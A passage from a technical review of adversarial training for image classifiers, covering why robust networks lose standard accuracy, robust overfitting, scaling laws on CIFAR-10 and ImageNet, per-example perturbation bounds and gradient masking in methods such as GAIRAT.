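Schmidt and colleagues' result explains low robust accuracy, but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Perturbed images with correct labels should, if anything, give the model more information. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which training on perturbed examples lowers standard accuracy even though the best possible model is both accurate and robust.

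In their problem, nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output equals the input. A few inputs lie slightly above or below a whole number, and their correct output is that whole number. The true function is therefore a staircase. With 40 noisy training examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is close to correct on almost every input. Adversarial training has to fit a flat step around each training example, and the resulting curve is inaccurate at the whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, no whole number is missing, and adversarial training gives a lower standard error than ordinary training. The loss is convex, so training cannot have got stuck in a poor local minimum.

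In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) reduced the problem to three inputs. Suppose the correct output is a sum of the inputs with weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. The one with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight.

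Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0) with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is wrong by 0.5. If the first two inputs are independent with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75. In adversarial training, the perturbed images correspond to the extra example. The harm comes from preferring small weights without regard to which inputs vary most, and it disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights.

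Unlabelled examples can also prevent the harm, because they reveal how much each input varies. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses them in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets, usually with a clean loss as well.

In the example with three inputs, this means choosing, from all the weights that fit both examples, the ones whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Those weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and their error is 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes that perturbations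 never change the correct output.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection.

| Training | Standard accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

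The unlabelled images raised both kinds of accuracy for both methods, which would not be expected if the data and ε alone set the limit. But they also improved the ordinary network. When both networks were trained with the images, the PGD-trained network's standard accuracy was still 4.6 points lower than the ordinary network's, compared with 7.9 points lower when neither was.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in standard accuracy narrowed as they added images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with robust networks falling behind ordinary ones as the number of images grew. Both trends can occur on the same kind of data. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that with a weak enough attacker the gap can widen with more data before it narrows and vanishes. The two groups disagree about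 MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the standard error. They attributed Tsipras and colleagues' result to a different initialisation of the network. Their prediction that more data would close the CIFAR-10 gap is an extrapolation, since training on all 50,000 images still leaves a gap of about 8 points at 8/255.

### Whether robust classifiers must be more complex

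More data will not help if the model can't represent a robust classifier. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which each input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, a linear classifier that adds them all up is right 97.7% of the time. The sum is typically only about 200 from zero, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift it by 5,000, which reduces the accuracy to almost zero. A classifier that uses a single input can't be fooled in this way, but it is right only 51% of the time.

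Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier avoids this trade-off. A slightly more complex classifier that rounds every input to +1 or −1 before adding them reaches 97.7% accuracy with or without the attack. The trade-off here is therefore due to the model class, whereas in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues it holds for every classifier.

Rounding adds little complexity, but a second example requires far more. Each input is a string of bits plus one extra number. The label is a function of the bits that takes exponentially long to compute, and the extra number is the label scaled down to size ε. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a similar idea to show a limit on learning. It describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly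 robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate linear one is easy to learn, yet the robust accuracy of any learning method averages below 51%. The existence of a robust classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from examples.

It is less clear whether complexity limits real networks. The wider of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost less standard accuracy, which fits Nakkiran's argument. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that more complex models tended to be more robust to most of the attacks tested, but not to Pixle, which uses only the model's output scores. Raghunathan and colleagues objected that adversarially trained networks already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, even under attack. This shows that the networks can fit the 50,000 boxes around those images, but a function that is also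 right on new images may be more complex.

Training can also fail when the network is large enough. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data in which some inputs separate the classes by a simple rule and others by a more complicated one. When ε was larger than the margin of the simple inputs, a classifier had to use both kinds to be perfectly robust, but adversarial training produced classifiers with 50% standard and robust accuracy, no better than guessing.

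### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network usually does better on test images the longer it trains. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell for the rest of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives accuracy under PGD in the maximum norm.

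| Data and bound | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The problem is distinct from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, and it also affects TRADES. When Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with TRADES, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4% at the end of training. The published TRADES result of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, and plain PGD training matched it with 56.8% when stopped at its best point. Much of the apparent improvement over Mądry and colleagues' result therefore came from when training stopped. The best checkpoints in these comparisons were chosen using the test images, which makes their figures somewhat too high, but the fall afterwards is probably much larger than this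 bias.

Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger and smaller networks, penalties on large weights, and data augmentation such as mixup, but none clearly beat stopping training early. Only training with additional unlabelled images did. This fits the view that there is too little data, although the results varied greatly from one epoch to the next.

Early stopping is still common, and Ye and colleagues used it in their 2026 comparison. Other methods try to prevent the overfitting itself. Wang and Liu compare their 2025 method with several of these. One is adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters as well as its inputs. Others average the parameters over training or soften the labels.

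Wang and Liu questioned the common assumption that networks don't learn hard adversarial examples well enough. In a PGD-trained network, they found that successful attacks changed the logits less than failed ones did. They concluded that training had made the network too insensitive to perturbations of the images on which attacks succeeded, and added a loss term that encourages the logits to change in proportion to the perturbation. Halfway to the adversarial image, for example, the logits should have changed half as much as they do at the adversarial image. A simpler possible explanation for the smaller changes is that an image close to the decision boundary needs only a small change in its logits to be misclassified.

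Robust overfitting is strong evidence that adversarial training generalises poorly, but it can't explain most of the lost standard accuracy. Even at its most robust checkpoint, Ye and colleagues' PGD-trained network had only 83.00% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

### How much error a small bound must cause

If data and models were unlimited, only the perturbation bound ε could make the most robust classifier less accurate than the best ordinary one. Morris and colleagues showed in an October 2026 theorem that the two classifiers' decision boundaries lie within a constant times ε of each other if the ordinary classifier's boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

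The boundary can shift more at a sharp corner because rounding the corner off shortens the boundary, which leaves fewer inputs within an attacker's reach. In a two-dimensional example, cutting a corner back by a distance r reduces robust error by an amount proportional to εr and increases standard error by an amount proportional to r³. These two effects balance when r is proportional to √ε.

The theorem is about distance, but its assumptions also limit standard error. The two classes are equally likely at the most accurate boundary, and the difference between their probabilities grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. If a smooth boundary shifts by a multiple of ε, the share of inputs that change sides is proportional to ε, and so is the average error each change adds. The added error is therefore at most proportional to ε², or to ε if the boundary has corners.

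The earlier example with one input, where the classes had centres at −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, follows this rule closely.

| ε | Shift of the boundary | Added standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.35 points |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 points |
| 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.02 points |

Halving ε halves the shift and cuts the added error to about a quarter. Nobody knows the constants for photographs. If they were moderate and the assumptions held, a bound as small as 8/255 would reduce accuracy very little, and most of the observed loss would have to come from limited data, models or training.

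Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, which gives the same limits with high probability. For a smooth boundary, it requires somewhat more than 1/ε^(2d) examples, roughly enough to put one in every ball of radius ε². For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, this number has more than 9,000 digits. Fewer examples would probably be enough if photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a training set of 50,000.

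## Whether more data and larger models remove the loss

If limited data and model size cause the loss of standard accuracy, the gap between robust and ordinary networks should shrink towards zero as datasets and models grow. If the cause lies in the data itself or the uniform bound, some of the gap should remain however large they become. Since 2019, researchers have expanded their training sets from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to hundreds of millions of synthetic ones, and to more than a billion images for ImageNet. The gap has narrowed a great deal but has not closed.

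### Extra photographs and synthetic images

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) was one of the papers that proposed robust self-training. In 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed its CIFAR-10 network at 89.69% standard accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. The same page includes a better-controlled comparison by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, who trained one 70-layer architecture with and without extra photographs.

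| CIFAR-10 bound | Extra photographs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 8/255 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Euclidean 0.5 | No | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| Euclidean 0.5 | Yes | 94.74% | 80.53% |

At 8/255, the photographs added 5.8 points of standard accuracy and 8.7 points of robustness, whereas changing α or β usually raises one and lowers the other. With the Euclidean bound, the larger dataset brought the robust network's standard accuracy close to the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the list, though that network trained only on the original images.

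Later work replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used up to 50 million such images and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.69%. Its CIFAR-100 network still leads the CIFAR-100 list on RobustBench, with 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy. The network's standard accuracy is 5.5 points below that of WideResNet-28-10, a smaller ordinary network trained without synthetic images.

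The generators learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images. The improvement therefore suggests that adversarial training on the 50,000 originals had left some of their information unused, and that the apparent shortage of data was partly a weakness of the training method.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to find out how far scaling could go by training many networks and fitting a formula to the results. They used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, and between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, ranging from poor to very good. They trained every network with TRADES at β = 5 and a bound of 8/255, and used nearly every image only once.

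To measure image quality, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when the two match. Their formula for the test loss is

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. With perfect synthetic images, A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. With imperfect images, E is larger by a factor of (1 + FID)^0.16, and B is smaller by a factor of (1 + FID)^0.28.

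For the largest network, 100 million images and the best generator (FID 1.65), the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss L to robust accuracy with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 71% here. Doubling the number of images would add about 1.2 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network would add about 0.7.

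With unlimited images of that quality and an unlimited network, the loss would fall to 0.56 and robust accuracy would level off at about 84%. Perfect images would raise this ceiling to about 90%. A second formula, which fits the poorest images better, has E = 0.52 and so a ceiling of about 87%. Both formulas are extrapolated a long way. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

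The formula was more useful for shorter extrapolations. It implied that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for the computation they used. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for their network of 267 million parameters. The best network in the study has 366 million parameters and was trained on the real images and 500 million synthetic ones, about 300 million of them distinct. It reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

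The 90% ceiling applies to robust accuracy. The study fits a law to the TRADES loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, but has no separate law for standard accuracy. Going from the network with 79 million parameters to the best one raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points and standard accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 93.11%. This gain is too small to tell whether standard accuracy would eventually match an ordinary network's.

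### The most robust models in late 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network is still the most robust on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, which led Bunzel's comparison with 75.28% under AutoAttack, adds an operation to that trained network that replaces a feature's value with its mean when the two are close. This operation blocks gradients that are useful to an attacker. An attack that computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of the operation lowers the robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also listed the original network as the leader, and according to Bunzel the CIFAR-10 lists held no model published after 2024.

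The leading robust network is only about two points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than ordinary WideResNets of 28 and 40 layers, which reach 96.0% and 95.34%. Mądry and colleagues' wide network was 7.9 points behind its ordinary counterpart. The newer comparison favours the robust network, though, because the ordinary ones are smaller and were trained without synthetic images. When Raghunathan and colleagues gave an ordinary network extra unlabelled images, its accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The best ordinary classifiers of any kind reach 99.5%, which is 5.8 points above the leading robust network.

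The largest experiment on ImageNet is AdvXL. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to make adversarial training practical on more than a billion images. Most of the training uses small images and a one-step attack, and a short final stage uses full-sized images and a three-step attack. Images from the web have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image with its caption. The table gives results for vision transformers of three sizes (B, L and H, from smallest to largest), tested with 20-step PGD at 4/255.

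| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Standard accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | None | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| L | None | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| H | None | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| L | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 83.3% | 68.2% |

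Without extra data, the largest network was no more robust than the middle one. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, it was 2.2 points more robust, so size helped only once there was enough data. The model in the fourth row was trained for as long as the one in the second, so its small gains on both measures come only from more varied images.

ViT-g/14, a still larger network with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, the highest robust accuracy reported for ImageNet at this bound. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison reached about 64%, so AdvXL is evidently missing from it. ViT-g/14 also resists attacks under norms not used in its training. Under attacks with a Euclidean bound of 2, it kept 70.4% accuracy, about 14 points more than the best earlier network trained in the maximum norm.

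AdvXL is strong evidence that scale improves both standard and robust accuracy, but weaker evidence that the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks disappears. The paper does not include an ordinary network trained on the same images. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier that Bunzel lists has 91.0% standard accuracy, 7.1 points more than AdvXL's ViT-g/14. When AdvXL moved from the H network to ViT-g/14, which has three times as many parameters, robust accuracy rose from 69.8% to 71.0%, but standard accuracy stayed at 83.9%.

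The same comparison is missing for vision-language models. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names, without any training on ImageNet labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version called ΔCLIP adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. It classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's ordinary CLIP.

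The loss of 1.8 points does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, which Wang, Xie and colleagues write came with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than OpenAI's and was trained on more images. On other test sets, ΔCLIP is 7.3 points ahead on sketches of the ImageNet classes but 31.4 points behind on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them. Comparing ΔCLIP with an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same captions, would show how much of these differences comes from adversarial training.

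### Changes that alter the true class

More data and larger models can help a network meet its training objective, but in some cases meeting that objective means giving the wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to the image x that makes people assign it a different class. Standard adversarial training assumes that its fixed bound ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every image.

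Balaji and colleagues' example of a bird image breaks this assumption, because changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 can make the bird look like a deer. A network that calls the altered image a deer agrees with people but fails the robustness test. If 7% of test images are like this, a classifier that always agrees with people can have a robust accuracy of at most 93%, and one that scores 100% must be wrong about the altered images. More data or a larger model would only help the network learn the wrong answer, so the uniform bound is a mistake for such images, not just a difficult target.

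A smaller bound would correct the objective for the bird. But the network could still misclassify some pictures that people see as a bird, because slightly brightening the whole photograph can change every pixel by more than that bound. No single bound works for both cases. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

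They tested the assumption on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to look more like it, as far as the bound permitted. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

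| Largest change | Made by | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The usual bound for MNIST is 0.3, so even there the assumption fails for at least a fifth of the digits. On the program's successful changes at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. These results come from only 21 digits, but the pattern was the same at 0.4. Networks trained with larger bounds also agreed with people less often.

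Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. Consistent with the proof, it kept the original label for 96% of the program's altered digits, but that label was often wrong by human judgment, and the network agreed with people on only about 60% of these digits. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence about standard accuracy. PGD training at 0.3 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by only 0.4 points, although many digits can change class within that bound. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the way MNIST was prepared. Its digits are centred and straightened, so altered digits like theirs may never appear in the test set, and a network can misclassify them without losing accuracy there. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8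 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but would be a poor guide to 8s in general. A bound that is too large for some images therefore lowers standard accuracy only if the altered images resemble real test images, or if fitting them makes the network worse on other images.

### How often this happens at 8/255

For photographs, most examples involve larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images and a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like the print on a shower curtain. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best estimate comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who examined the 2,629 test images their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence. The people also classified the unaltered versions.

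Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog where the label was "horse". The others no longer showed anything clearly. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so more than a fifth of its failures under attack may not be real failures.

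If people had correctly classified all the images on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. That is very close to the scaling law's ceiling of about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both numbers. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the second version of the law gives a ceiling of 87%, and the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted.

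The count of 727 could be too high or too low. The three raters all belonged to the research team. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions, but still got roughly one in nine of those wrong. The network also misclassifies 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack. Some of the invalid images were therefore probably unclear from the start. But the raters did not see the 7,371 images on which the attack failed, and some of those may also have a change within 8/255 that would alter their class.

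The same thing can happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks halfway between a horse and a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. They suggest removing such images from training as well as from tests, but they call this result preliminary and do not estimate how many training images it affects. The example is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that no two differently labelled CIFAR-10 images lie within 16/255 of each other, because the altered horse is not in the dataset.

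Large robust networks also classify images differently from people when no bounded attack produced the images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used a generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently assign it to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers tested this way matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair matched each choice, but none of the four did clearly better than the others, even though their standard accuracies ranged from 71.0% to 79.7%. On the same pictures, 17 other robust classifiers matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More accurate and more robust networks have evidently not yet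 learned to divide the classes as people do.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Results from larger datasets and models fit the third explanation best so far. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap between adversarially trained networks and similar ordinary ones has fallen from about eight points to about two, while robust accuracy has risen. The remaining gap could still be due to a limit set by the data, or to the uniform bound, since at least some CIFAR-10 images change class within 8/255.

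Researchers still need to measure how the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and robust networks changes with scale. They could do this with Bartoldson and colleagues' design by also training an ordinary network with the same architecture and images for every robust one. They could then fit a law to the gap, with a constant term for the part that no amount of data or parameters removes. A constant close to zero would mean that limited data and model size cause almost all of the loss.

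If the constant were clearly above zero, a second set of runs could separate the other two explanations. These runs would use a smaller bound for the training images that people judge to change class within 8/255, and keep 8/255 for the rest. If the uniform bound is the cause, the constant should shrink towards zero. If fragile but useful patterns are the cause, most of it should remain, because an attacker can reverse such patterns without changing what a person sees. The robustness tests would have to exclude changes that alter the true class, or they could count correct predictions as errors. The main obstacle is labelling, since people would have to judge attacked versions of the training images, and CIFAR-10 alone has 50,000 training images.

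## Whether per-example bounds improve the trade-off

Until someone runs that experiment, the existing per-example methods are the best test of the uniform-bound view. Most of them raise standard accuracy, but a smaller fixed ε or a larger clean weight α also does this, with some loss of robustness. Per-example bounds improve the trade-off only if they reach combinations of standard and robust accuracy that no uniform setting reaches.

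### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing a per-example method with a single fixed-bound network is not enough to show that the method improves the trade-off. In the SORA runs described earlier, cutting the average step from 8/255 to 6/255 raised standard accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 3.0. A per-example method with the same result would look like an improvement if compared only with the 8/255 network. A fair comparison therefore needs networks trained at a range of fixed bounds, with the same schedule and the same treatment of misclassified images.

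Robustness should be measured with AutoAttack, because gains under PGD can disappear under AutoAttack. The method in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* outperformed the fixed-bound method it was compared with by 4.1 points under PGD but only 0.02 under AutoAttack. The tests should also cover several perturbation bounds, since per-example training can improve robustness to small perturbations but reduce robustness to large ones, as happened on ImageNet.

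| Method | Fixed training bounds in the comparison | AutoAttack | Test bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance adaptive training (Balaji and colleagues) | 1/255 to 8/255 | No | Many, with PGD |
| MMA (Ding and colleagues) | 8/255, 16/255, 24/255 | Only in later papers | 8/255, 16/255 |
| Margin weighting (Fakorede and colleagues) | 8/255 | Yes | 8/255; also 6/255 to 12/255 with PGD |
| Dynamic guidance (*Mitigating Error Amplification*) | 8/255 | Yes | 8/255 |
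| RAAT (*Robust Alignment*) | 8/255 | Yes | 8/255 |

None of the five studies meets all three requirements. Balaji and colleagues made the best comparison with fixed bounds, and their adaptive networks lay above the fixed-bound curve on both CIFAR datasets. But they measured robustness only with PGD and transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network. Under PGD, the wide CIFAR-10 network with adaptive bounds was 1.7 points ahead of the fixed-bound one. Under the transfer attack, it was 4.6 points behind, at 58.20% against 62.77%. With ResNet-18, the two were level under the transfer attack. These results don't establish how the networks would rank under AutoAttack.

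The adaptive bounds may also not explain the whole gain, because only the adaptive networks trained on misclassified images without attacking them. This rule doesn't require a search for individual bounds, although it can be described as a per-example bound of zero, and a designer could combine it with a uniform bound of 8/255 for every other image. It also gives more weight to the clean loss, which tends to raise standard accuracy by itself. Standard accuracy rose by about nine points on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. The larger gain on CIFAR-100, where networks misclassify far more images, is consistent with the clean loss contributing, but there was also more lost accuracy to recover there. Training a fixed-bound network with the same rule for misclassified images would settle the question.

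Fakorede and colleagues did use AutoAttack, and they also applied the method to TRADES and MART. Their study has no fixed-bound network with the same warm-up, but the runs with k = 0.10 are a good substitute because their bounds are nearly uniform. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, for a wide network on CIFAR-10.

| Objective | Fixed bound, no warm-up | Nearly uniform bounds, warm-up | Chosen k, warm-up |
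|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0 | 86.21% / 51.92% | 88.93% / 51.67% | 86.82% / 54.16% |
| TRADES | 84.70% / 53.06% | 86.82% / 53.76% | 86.09% / 54.38% |
| MART | 84.17% / 51.11% | 88.21% / 52.16% | 85.70% / 53.80% |

With all three objectives, the warm-up and nearly uniform bounds raise standard accuracy by 2.1 to 4.0 points and leave robustness about the same or slightly higher. Making the bounds more unequal lowers standard accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points and raises robustness by 0.6 to 2.5 points. So with TRADES and MART as well, the gain in standard accuracy comes from the warm-up, and the per-example bounds trade some of it for robustness.

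That trade-off may still be better than the one from a larger uniform bound. In Wang and Liu's test of ReBAT, a larger uniform bound lowered standard accuracy by 4.5 points and added almost no robustness. ReBAT is a different method, so this is only a hint. The missing runs would use the same warm-up, followed by fixed bounds of 9/255, 10/255 and so on.

The sweep of k also shows that choosing k by accuracy under PGD alone would have selected a network less robust to AutoAttack. As k rose from 0.58 to 1.2 with the PGD objective, accuracy under PGD increased from 59.18% to 59.69%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.16% to 53.50%.

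### Opposite treatments of boundary examples

Researchers disagree about boundary examples, the training images that the network classifies correctly but that a very small perturbation can push into another class. Per-example methods are based on the assumption that these images need a gentler attack, but other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same observation.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives these images more weight. Every image keeps the same perturbation bound, but the fewer PGD steps the network withstands before misclassifying an image, the more weight that image's adversarial loss gets. According to Gao and colleagues, the method then rescales the weights to average 1, and it starts with a period in which all weights equal 1. Suppose the network withstands 0, 2, 10 and 10 steps on four images, and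 the raw weights are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the final weights are 2, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The argument for this is that a network soon resists attacks on most of its training images, especially after the learning rate drops. The combined loss on these images then outweighs the loss on the few that an attacker can still exploit. In its inventors' tests, GAIRAT had a higher error than standard adversarial training on attacked training images and a lower one on attacked test images, which suggested that it reduced robust overfitting. MAIL, a 2021 method, follows the same idea but replaces the step count, which its inventors considered unreliable, with differences between class probabilities.

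MMA relaxes the robustness requirement for examples near the decision boundary by attacking them only as far as that boundary. HAT, from 2022, has a similar aim and adds artificial helper examples to training to avoid excessively large margins. Supporters of per-example bounds argue that a network has to memorise an image near the boundary to label its whole perturbation box confidently, which makes the decision boundary more complicated and less accurate on new images.

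Fakorede and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 using the same wide network, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. One of their attacks, SPSA, estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of using its actual gradients.

| Training | Standard accuracy | 20-step PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound, equal weights | 86.21% | 56.12% | 61.05% | 51.92% |
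| GAIRAT | 85.41% | 60.76% | 52.32% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | 86.81% | 60.49% | 59.25% | 47.11% |
| MMA | 86.29% | 57.12% | 59.87% | 44.52% |

All three methods beat standard adversarial training under PGD, but fall 4.8 to 9.6 points below it under AutoAttack. Their standard accuracy is within a point of the fixed-bound network's, so neither treatment of boundary examples improves the trade-off. MMA's result counts more against the uniform-bound view, because MMA varies the bounds themselves. Ding and colleagues noticed that the loss is flat around MMA's training images, which may be why PGD overestimates its robustness.

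HAT loses less robust accuracy per point of standard accuracy gained than MAIL, MMA or GAIRAT. *Robust Alignment* lists AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, gathered from earlier papers whose training settings differ. HAT has 59.19% standard and 23.75% robust accuracy, while PGD training with a fixed bound has 56.56% and 25.02%. Compared with PGD training, HAT gains 2.6 points of standard accuracy and loses 1.3 points of robust accuracy. MAIL gains 4.2 and loses 2.6, MMA gains 4.0 and loses 6.6, and GAIRAT gains 1.9 and loses 7.5. Without a sweep of fixed bounds on the same network, we can't tell whether HAT improves the trade-off or whether a different fixed bound would give the same result.

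### Why GAIRAT's robustness fell

GAIRAT's result under SPSA is a sign of gradient masking. SPSA was weaker than PGD against the fixed-bound network, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by 8 points more than PGD did.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) had already exposed the problem with a simple attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They multiplied the network's logits by ten while computing the attack, which changes the direction in which PGD moves the image. The table gives their results for wide CIFAR-10 networks with a bound of 0.031, about 8/255.

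| Training | Standard accuracy | 20-step PGD | PGD, logits multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 88.18% | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% |

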